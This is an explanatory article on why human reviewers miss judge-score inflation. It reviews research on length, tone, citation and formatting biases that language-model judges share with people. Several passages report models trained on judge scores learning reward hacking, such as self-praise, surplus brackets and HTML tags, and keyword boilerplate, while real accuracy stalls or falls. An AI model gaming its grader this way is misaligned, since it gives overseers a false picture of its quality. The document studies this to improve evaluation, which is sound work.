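# Why human reviewers mistake judge-score inflation for real quality gains

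## What an inflated judge score is and why people spot-check it

A judge is a language model that scores or compares another model's answers during training or testing. Developers use judges because paying people to read every answer costs too much, and much of what people ask for (advice, a summary, an explanation of a contract) has no answer key that a program could check. The judge score is the rating or win rate that the judge gives. Training a model to raise this score can increase it by more than the answers improve, which is called score inflation. People usually check for inflation by reading a sample of the answers. This check is less reliable if they favour the same surface features as the judge, and the sample itself does not reveal whether they do.

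Whether a judge's scores are inflated matters more as more organisations use automated judges. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI systems.

### How a judge scores an answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes judging formats that are still in use. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. GPT-4 scored each turn out of ten on MT-Bench, the paper's set of 80 two-turn questions. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when there are many models, since the number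 of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading requires fewer, but its scores are likely to shift more when someone replaces the judge with a different model.

A developer can also put a reference answer into the judge's prompt. Without one, the judge can rely only on the text it is given and what it learned in training. On ten maths questions, each shown in two orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference answer in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem on its own and still get it wrong when shown a mistaken solution. The best judges have improved a great deal since these 2023 results, but a judge still starts from how an answer reads.

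### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more answers like those with high rewards. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this as "reinforcing strategies that result in a higher reward". Any judge score can serve as the reward. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the algorithm makes answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

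Instead of a prompted judge, some developers use a learned reward model, a network they train on human comparisons to output a score directly. Its errors come from the people who labelled its training data, while a prompted judge's errors come from its general training and its instructions, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

This procedure doesn't separate a point earned by a better argument from a point earned by a longer one. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, give a reason to expect that style will often spread more easily than substance. In 814 training runs, they taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with different graders supplying the reward, and then tested the models on new questions. Graders that had the right answers added only about one corrected answer per hundred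 new questions. The form of the answers carried over much better, and a grader that rewarded length produced longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The model has to answer new questions without the grader, but it can apply a habit such as writing at length to any question. These were small models and short runs on factual recall, so longer training on reasoning or coding may well teach more substance.

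Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made the inflation visible in an experiment reported in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They took a prompted judge that graded answers against written criteria and added 0.5 to its score whenever an answer showed one chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. Then they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score. In six of eight settings the model learned to produce the feature that earned the bonus, and typically the combined score kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model that learned to praise itself on medical questions fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on a health benchmark, whereas the same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. Some of the affected models lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that is also scored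 by a language-model judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the behaviors these models had learned happened to suit that judge too.

Wang and colleagues planted the biases themselves, so their experiment shows that training will often find an existing bias, but not how large the biases of ordinary judges are. Training can also exploit biases that nobody planted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a small judge that graded solutions to school maths problems from 1 to 5, with the true answer in its prompt. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the trained model had started adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. Judge scores can also be inflated without changing a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated optimiser that could only rewrite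 a prompt raised the judge score by wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of keywords that the judge weighted heavily.

### Style, substance and the border between them

Substance is what makes an answer right and useful: correctness, relevance, completeness, working code. Style covers the features that can change without changing the substance, such as length, formatting, tone and expressed confidence. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. Model A produces good code and accurate facts in terse replies. Model B is less often correct but writes long, fluent, well-formatted replies. Chatbot Arena is a public site that shows users a pair of anonymous answers, and a user choosing between these two models would cast a single vote that mixes style and substance.

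An early result shows that a judge score can rise sharply with little change in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. A version trained on far more conversations reached 47.1 on MMLU but only 6.00 on MT-Bench. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 rates highly. But part of the jump was surely real, because the starting model had no training in following instructions, and an answer that addresses the question is more useful than one that rambles, whatever the model's MMLU score.

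That objection applies widely, and nobody has fully resolved it. Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a confounding style feature is partly a matter of interpretation. A worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Arena's *Sentiment Control* similarly acknowledges that positive tone may go with better answers for independent reasons. When Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B with one judge, its replies doubled in length as it switched to complete sentences, and it corrected about a third of its earlier mistakes.

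The overlap also affects which features training exploits. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the model sooner exploited the planted features that more often accompanied successful answers early on. This happened at step 68 in the fastest run and step 478 in the slowest. Six runs is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, the features hardest to tell apart from quality will tend to inflate a score first.

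For a given review, reviewers only need to decide in advance where style ends and substance begins, and write it down. One workable test is whether an editor could remove a feature without losing a correct claim, a necessary step or a working line of code. By that test, padding is style and a worked step is substance. Two honest reviewers may still classify some features differently, such as a numbered list, which does help a hurried reader.

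### The human spot check and its assumption

In a spot check, a person reads a small sample of answers and rates them, or picks the better of two, without verifying them systematically. People are the natural choice because the answers are meant for them, and having them read a few hundred costs little compared with a training run. OpenAI recommends this kind of comparison in *Graders*, its guide to model graders, a product it is now retiring. According to the guide, a model that has learned to exploit its grader will score well with the grader and poorly with expert human evaluators. That is surely right for surplus brackets and HTML tags, which anyone would notice after opening three of those answers.

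Published evaluations give an idea of the usual scale of these checks, although most aim to validate a judge rather than a gain from training. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) had five annotators, four of whom also wrote the paper, rate 198 outputs from one model, a 5% sample, on a five-point scale. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) had four annotators rate how appropriate the judge's verdicts were on 250 responses. Showing annotators the verdict in this way can pull them towards it. When people in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. These participants found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

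Spot-checking relies on reviewers' errors being independent of the judge's, even when reviewers never see the judge's verdict. Suppose a judge and a reviewer each pass 20 of every 100 wrong answers. About four of those 100 get past both if the two err for unrelated reasons, but as many as 20 do if the same confident tone misleads them both.

Training makes errors shared by the judge and the reviewer a bigger problem, because it produces more of whatever the judge passes. After training, most of the wrong answers the reviewer sees are ones the judge has already passed. A reviewer whose errors are independent of the judge's would still catch 80% of them, but one with exactly the judge's weakness would catch none and would honestly report an improvement. In experiments, trained models have misled reviewers in roughly this way, and people share several of judges' known preferences.

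Adding reviewers does not remove an error they share. Yue and Vance found that four judges from four different laboratories rejected largely the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. They also found that a majority vote of five judges did the same damage to the trained model as a single judge. This evidence covers only models, but the same statistics apply to a panel of people, where averaging reduces the scatter between reviewers but not their shared bias.

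### What agreement between judges and people proves

Developers often respond to worries about judges by saying that strong judges agree with people about 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other. The figure comes from the 2023 MT-Bench study, in which Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models and gathered around 3,000 votes. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%.

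The raw figure has barely moved since. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, on the MT-Bench comparisons and got raw agreement between 79% and 85%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, came out between 0.38 and 0.51. (Part of that drop probably comes from ties, which the raw figure excludes. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.)

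Their comparison across benchmarks is more relevant to inflation. JudgeBench's labels record which answer is objectively correct, while MT-Bench's record which answer people preferred. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B matched 66% of the labels and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96%. On MT-Bench, they matched 84% and 85%. Agreement with people therefore barely distinguished a judge that often picks the wrong answer from one that rarely does. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports a related failure in which judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

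Two further findings make the 80% figure weaker grounds for trusting any particular judge. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement rises from about 70% when the two models are closely matched to nearly 100% when one is much better. The versions of a model before and after a round of training will often be closely matched. Agreement on a small sample also may not hold on a larger one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge prompt had 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

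A judge's agreement with human labels supports the judge only if the labels are sound. Measurement theorists call this kind of agreement between two instruments convergent validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) challenges the usual defence of judges on this point, arguing that researchers have never agreed on what human evaluators should measure or how. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds that judges fine-tuned on human ratings inherit the biases in them.

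Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this point most strongly in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They borrow the survey-research term "non-attitude", which means an answer someone gives without holding an opinion. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. They write that if a developer validates a judge against labels like these, "high agreement is meaningless".

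Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence is narrower than that sentence might suggest. They chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency, much of their data concerns harm and values, and they accept that people probably do hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. In a spot check, consistent bias is a bigger danger than instability. A reviewer who favors long answers will still favor them next week and pass any consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

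*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), however, concludes from earlier studies that well-prompted judges match or exceed the level of agreement among people in subjective domains. That is a good reason to use a judge when the only aim is to please readers, since no fact lies behind the preference, but a much weaker one when an answer can be wrong.

### Two readings that fit opposite stories

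A simple model makes the difficulty exact. Let Q stand for the substance of an answer, in points on the rating scale, and S for the amount of some style feature. Then:

judge score = Q + aS

human rating = Q + bS

The coefficient a is the number of points the judge adds for each unit of style, and b is the number people add. If both are above zero, people and the judge share a bias. Wang and colleagues write the judge score in almost the same form, as true reward plus a bias term and random noise. Averaging over many answers removes most of the noise, so the equations here leave it out.

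Suppose training raises S by 2 and leaves Q unchanged, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. The judge score rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the human rating by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and both gains come entirely from style.

Now suppose Q has risen by 0.8 and S has again risen by 2, with a = 0.1 and b = 0. The judge score rises by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, and the human rating rises by 0.8. Both readings are the same as before, but this time the answers are much better, the reviewers are unbiased, and the judge score is only slightly inflated.

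Many other combinations fit as well:

| Change in substance (Q) | Change in style (S) | Judge's bias (a) | People's bias (b) | Judge score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +2 | 0.1 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| +0.4 | +2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| 0 | +2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| −0.2 | +2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

The human rating rises a little less than the judge score in every row, including the last, where the answers have become worse. A reviewer who saw the gap in that row might wrongly conclude that people had corrected a slight inflation in the judge score. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels Q and leaves (a − b)S, so the gap depends on how far the two biases differ, not on how large they are. If a and b are equal, there is no gap, however large the inflation.

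Counting words or headings can give a value for S, but that still leaves three unknowns, Q, a and b, in two equations. A second judge adds an equation but also another unknown bias. More reviewers make the human rating more precise but don't remove b. Agreement with people is also a poor way to choose a judge, because it is highest when a equals b. If people are biased, a judge with the same bias will look better than an unbiased one.

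In practice, biases vary with the question and the reviewer, several style features change at once, and some of S may belong in Q. These complications add unknowns, which makes the two readings harder to interpret. Knowing a or b from another source would help. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between answer length and the verdicts of their 21 judges. If a were that small for every style feature, the all-style case could not arise. But their result covers only length, under one set of grading instructions, on answers that had not been optimized to score well with those judges.

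A third measure that responds little to style can distinguish the two cases. It can be written as Q + cS, with c close to zero. If c were exactly zero, the measure would be 0 in the all-style case and 0.8 in the case of real improvement. A small nonzero c would also work, since at c = 0.05 the values would be 0.1 and 0.9, which are still far apart. Someone does have to establish that c is small without relying on human ratings, which may contain the bias in question. One way is to lengthen or polish a set of answers while leaving every claim unchanged, and see whether the measure changes.

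## Which biases human reviewers share with model judges

The judge's bias, a, and the human bias, b, in the equations above vary by feature, so anyone planning a review has to consider length, tone, citations and formatting separately. Researchers have estimated human and judge preferences for all four, though often on different answers, and most of the judges they tested are older than current models.

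### Length

People and judges both tend to favour longer answers. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, expressed this preference in rating points. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena turn many pairwise votes into one rating per model, and a model with a higher rating should win more of its comparisons. Dekoninck and colleagues added terms for features of the answers themselves. In simplified form:

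rating in one comparison = base rating + α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + ...

Each f measures one feature of the answer, such as its length, and each α is a weight that all models share. The weights estimate how far a feature shifts votes after allowing for the general strength of the models. Dekoninck and colleagues fitted one set of weights to human votes from Chatbot Arena and another to judges' verdicts from a benchmark called WildBench. Multiplying each weight by the average difference between the two answers in a comparison gives the typical effect in rating points:

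| Feature | Effect with people | Effect with judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +41 | +48 |
| Order in which the answers appear | +3 | +38 |
| Readability | +11 | −4 |
| Positive sentiment | +8 | 0 |
| Repetitiveness | −5 | +9 |
| Formality | −15 | −4 |

The first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena were 50 points apart, so a typical difference in length mattered nearly as much to voters as the gap between those two models. The effects of 41 and 48 are close partly by coincidence. The judges gave length almost twice the weight that people did (252 against 131), and the two effects are similar only because the answers the judges compared differed less in length.

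In *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), both people and GPT-4 preferred answers that were longer, on average, than the ones they rejected. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the answers they rejected averaged 160. In about 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model with a reference model, the averages were 325 and 239. Better models may also write longer answers, which would widen both gaps even without a bias toward length.

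Some of the preference for length is a preference for information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, used GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often, but an answer that repeated the same text three times lost more often than it won. Length alone therefore does not explain GPT-4's preferences, and part of the length effect belongs in Q, the substance term. It is hard to say how large that part is, because Hu and colleagues measured information by entropy, roughly how unpredictable a text is, which cannot separate correct detail from invented detail. When they prompted GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical, its win rate against its own default answers rose from 50% to 70%, and some of that gain could well have come from padding.

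Judges also differ from one another. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges 50 pairs of answers, each with a short answer and an expanded version that was on average almost three times as long. He scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o (−0.04) showed little preference and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly favored the shorter answers. When asked to reason step by step before the verdict, GPT-4o scored +0.26 and Claude +0.06. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias under one set of grading instructions, but Soumik's result suggests that it could reappear under others.

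Human panels vary at least as much as model judges in how strongly they favour longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compares researchers' choices between answers to scientific questions with those of four open-weight judges on the same pairs, using two collections. It reports how much an answer's probability of winning changes when its lead in length grows by one standard deviation. In the larger collection, with 12,249 comparisons, the probability fell by about 1 percentage point with people, a change that could be random. In the smaller one, with 169 comparisons, it rose by 21 points with people and by 6 to 11 points with three of the four judges. The experts in that collection favoured length more than any of the judges did, although the longer answers may also have been more complete. A developer therefore can't assume that a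 panel of experts won't be swayed by length.

### Assertive tone

The most detailed evidence on tone covers only human raters. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what goes into the single overall score that people give an answer. Crowdworkers marked whether each of 900 texts contained any of ten types of error: harmful content, poor fluency, exceeding the scope of a chatbot (for instance by offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, most of them written by four language models and the rest human-written references. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

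Hosking and colleagues then estimated how many points each type of error takes off the overall score, using a lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The other four types occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the regression could hardly have detected their effect. Because crowdworkers also marked the errors, the low weight for factual errors could mean either that raters care little about them or that they fail to find them. In both cases, a wrong answer can still get a good rating in a spot check.

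In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers by putting hidden instructions in front of the prompts. These told the models to answer cautiously and uncertainly, authoritatively and persuasively, in short and simple words, or in complex and technical language. With a fifth set that had no such instruction, this gave 1,500 outputs. One group of people rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended. Because the instructions might also have changed the errors, the three researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each error type. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the comparison below leaves refusals out.

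| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious, uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative, persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Short, simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex, technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

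Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers under every instruction, and the gap was much larger for authoritative answers than for cautious ones. For every 100 factual errors implied by the researchers' rate, crowdworkers reported about 57 in the cautious answers and only 9 in the authoritative ones. The authoritative answers were about three times as accurate as the cautious ones by the crowdworkers' count, but contained about twice as many errors by the researchers' count.

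The researchers' error rates are rough because 300 examples spread over five instructions leave only about 60 for each. The rates of 12.5% and 24.6% probably rest on about 6 and 14 wrong answers. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain their lower error rate. None of this explains why crowdworkers reported fewer errors where the researchers found more. Complex language had no similar effect on the factual errors that crowdworkers reported, so the problem seems to come more from a confident tone than from difficult wording.

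Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. It's unclear whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers simply came across as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence that training makes use of this link. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

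No equally detailed experiment covers model judges. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, 7.3% of the answers people preferred had an "affirmative" tone, against 6.5% of those people rejected. For GPT-4 the shares were 10.1% and 9.1%, nearly the same ratio. Zhang and colleagues also built 200 pairs of answers that differed only in this tone, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the affirmative version 89% of the time. This preference is much stronger than the raw shares suggest, so a judge can be very sensitive to a feature that few answers in ordinary data have. An affirmative tone is not quite the same as assertiveness about facts, so the size of the judges' bias towards confident errors remains uncertain.

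### Citations and other signs of authority

A citation can persuade a reader who never checks it. *BiasScope* (2026) defines authority bias in judges as relying too much on cited literature, institutions, famous names or phrases such as "studies show", while neglecting whether the content is accurate. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for it by adding book citations, website references and quotations from well-known people to answers.

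Ordinary users also reward irrelevant citations. *Search Arena* (2025) examined which answers users preferred from models that can search the web, and sorted the citations by whether the source supported the claim, was irrelevant to it, or contradicted it. Supporting citations raised an answer's chance of being preferred, with a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones raised it almost as much, with 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Users apparently rewarded the presence of a citation and seldom checked the source. A model could therefore gain almost as much with these users by adding loosely related links as by finding sources that support its claims.

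In both collections, the experts studied by Hou and colleagues preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but contained fewer citations overall. In the smaller collection, some answers cited sources missing from their reference lists or listed sources they never cited in the text. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches was associated with a drop of 10 percentage points in an answer's chance of winning. The model judges applied no comparable penalty. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the citations caused the preferences.

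The experts could open the cited sources, while the judges saw only the text. But a reader can notice a mismatched reference without opening the source, so the penalty does not show that the experts checked whether sources supported the claims. Hou and colleagues warn that experts, too, may assess citations lazily.

Hou and colleagues also deliberately damaged the reference lists. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered a judge's preference for the answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses between entries, so that links no longer led to the sources listed, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges. An incorrect past year lowered the preference more than an impossible future year did. The judges were clearly sensitive to the reference list, but this pattern is odd for a judge that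 is checking whether the references are genuine.

Reviewers who spot-check cited answers without following the links would probably miss irrelevant citations. Experts may reject an untidy reference list that a judge accepts, but neither study shows that they catch a tidy list of irrelevant sources.

### Formatting

According to Zhang and colleagues, people and GPT-4 both favour bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. On pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 90% of the time, with emojis 87%, with links 87% and with a list 76%. An unbiased judge would choose each version about 50% of the time.

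*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested people on similar pairs. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had passed through the same process. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The study also tested four learned reward models and three prompted judges. They favoured answers with lists in 89.5% of cases, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. Together, these figures suggest that people also chose the list about three-quarters of the time. A liking for lists is therefore a good candidate for a shared bias, or for a shared response to a real advantage of lists.

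Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullets and bold text, gave a different result in the study by Soumik. Two people chose between a markdown version and a plain prose version of the same content, for 30 pairs, and five judges did the same:

| Reviewer or judge | Share preferring markdown |
|---|---|
| People (average of two) | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
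| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

Four of the five judges favoured markdown far more than the two people did, but the human figure of 57% is uncertain. One of the two people was Soumik himself, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. Soumik dropped a third volunteer's votes because that person had picked the first answer every time. He puts the margin of error on the 57% at about 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro is still well above that range, but Llama is close to the edge of it.

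In Soumik's larger set of 50 pairs, the judges' preference for markdown also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematical and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing and slightly preferred it for coding. Soumik accepts that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to use. If so, some of the preference is not bias. Soumik's human results may differ from those of Bharadwaj and colleagues for the same reason, since the two studies used different questions, but two raters are too few to tell.

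### Biases that a spot check can expose

When people are indifferent to a feature that the judge likes, b is close to zero and the human rating depends on substance alone. Suppose the only effect of training is that the model now writes every answer in markdown. By Soumik's figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro would prefer the new answers 97% of the time and human reviewers about 57%. A developer who compared both on the same pairs would see a 40-point gap and have good reason to suspect the judge. If the model had instead learned to write lists, then by Bharadwaj and colleagues' figures the judge might prefer the new answers about 90% of the time and people about 75%, which many developers would read as confirming the judge's preference.

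People may also help to expose excessive agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that prompted judges preferred the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. The learned reward models were closer to people. On vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Vagueness was also among the features on which prompted judges differed most from people. Human reviewers doing a spot check should therefore have a fair chance of noticing that training has made answers vaguer.

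Dekoninck and colleagues found that two features even had opposite effects on human and judge ratings. More readable answers gained 11 rating points with people and lost 4 with judges. More repetitive answers lost 5 points with people and gained 9 with judges, with repetitiveness computed from the number of distinct tokens (the word fragments that models process). If a model learned to write dense, repetitive text, its judge score would rise while its human ratings fell, and a spot check of reasonable size could detect this. However, the human votes and judge verdicts came from different sets of answers, and effects this small might not reappear on a shared set.

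The model judges in that study also had a much stronger preference than the human reviewers for an answer based on whether it came first or second, at 38 points against 3. This bias now matters less, since Soumik found hardly any of it in his five judges and a developer can remove most of it by showing each pair in both orders.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three recent model judges rate the behaviour of 25 models. The judges' average verbosity rating for a model correlated with the length of its answers at 0.87. People's ratings also correlated with length, but less strongly, at 0.44. Contreras defined verbosity as unsolicited additions such as disclaimers and preambles, so the judges may have used length as a substitute for what they were supposed to rate.

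Most of the gap could come from noise in the human ratings, though. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 answers, and Contreras estimates the reliability of their verbosity scores at 0.31 (1 means no random error). Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, about 0.56 here, so correcting for it raises the correlation from 0.44 to 0.79, not far below the judges' figure. The raters also scored how wordy an answer was, not whether they liked it. The study therefore gives little reason to think that length doesn't affect people's preferences, and the voting data above suggest that it does.

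### Why reviewers rely on tone

Reviewers notice an answer's tone just by reading it, but checking whether the answer is true takes more work. Hosking and colleagues told their error-checkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60 pence per pair of answers, twice the rate for an overall rating. The crowdworkers still reported factual errors in only 4.3% of the ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance) than about refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot.

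When checking takes a lot of effort, people rely on cues, which are easily noticed features that often accompany the quality they care about. This is usually sensible, since someone who speaks confidently about plumbing often does understand it, and a long explanation usually contains more points than a short one. Hosking and colleagues connect their findings to research on speech, in which listeners judge a speaker's intelligence and credibility partly by accent and manner. A cue stops being useful when its source can produce it without the knowledge behind it, and training on a judge score can cause this. If the judge rewards a confident tone, the model learns to sound confident on every question, including the ones it gets wrong.

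A second mechanism is the halo effect, in which a general impression colours ratings of specific qualities. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of it in a test of whether crowdworkers were paying attention. In some pairs, one of the two answers belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers rated the mismatched answer lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. They also correctly marked the mismatched answers down for irrelevance and for inconsistency with the request.

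Crowdworkers also marked down answers paired with the wrong question for factual errors and self-contradiction. An accurate, consistent recipe is still accurate and consistent under a question about bicycle repair, and the instructions had told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. Ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting did not fall in this way. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people formed a poor first impression and then assumed that a bad answer must contain errors. Some may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong for this question", despite the instructions. That could explain the lower ratings for factuality, but hardly those for self-contradiction.

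In this test the general impression lowered the ratings, but in a spot check of a model trained on a judge score it would more often raise them. A fluent, well-organised answer makes a good first impression, and the reviewer may then look less hard for mistakes. Adding a separate box for accuracy to the rating form does not solve this, since Hosking and colleagues had one and the general impression still affected the accuracy ratings. It may still help a little, because people who went through the list of errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed those errors more closely than people who did not. Directing attention to errors gives more weight to the ones reviewers find, but it does not help them find errors hidden by a confident tone.

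### How judges inherit preferences from people

Judges also share biases with people because they learn from people. A reward model learns directly from the human labels in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the training data for their four reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

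These people may have had good reasons, since structured answers in ordinary data could well be better in other respects. The labels do not record why someone preferred an answer, so a reward model trained to predict them will learn to score structure highly whatever the reason was. The pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues constructed show this more clearly because the other qualities of the answers stay roughly equal. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, while the reward model had learned to favor them from a loose association in its training data.

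Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time, which is almost neutral. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data, and the new reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Llama-3-8B wrote more bold text and more lists after they trained it with these reward models. It also did so when they trained it with the reward model built without examples of either.

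People's mild preferences can therefore become strong in the judge and even stronger in the trained model. Then a is larger than b and both are above zero, so a purely stylistic gain raises both readings.

The evidence that prompted judges inherit their biases from people is less direct. Their developers have usually trained them on human preferences too, but the data is undisclosed and the training included much else. Inheritance would explain why these judges, like people, favour long answers and lists. It doesn't easily explain why they favour flattery more than people do, or why GPT-4 favours emojis when people don't, unless training exaggerated a slight preference in the data.

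Grading instructions also affect how strongly a preference influences the score. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's format preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where it had graded helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. The answers it preferred there averaged 198 words and the others 175, a difference of 13%. The difference was 36% on AlpacaEval, where it had simply picked the better answer. The two datasets contain different answers, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

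## Cases in which people approved gains that were not real

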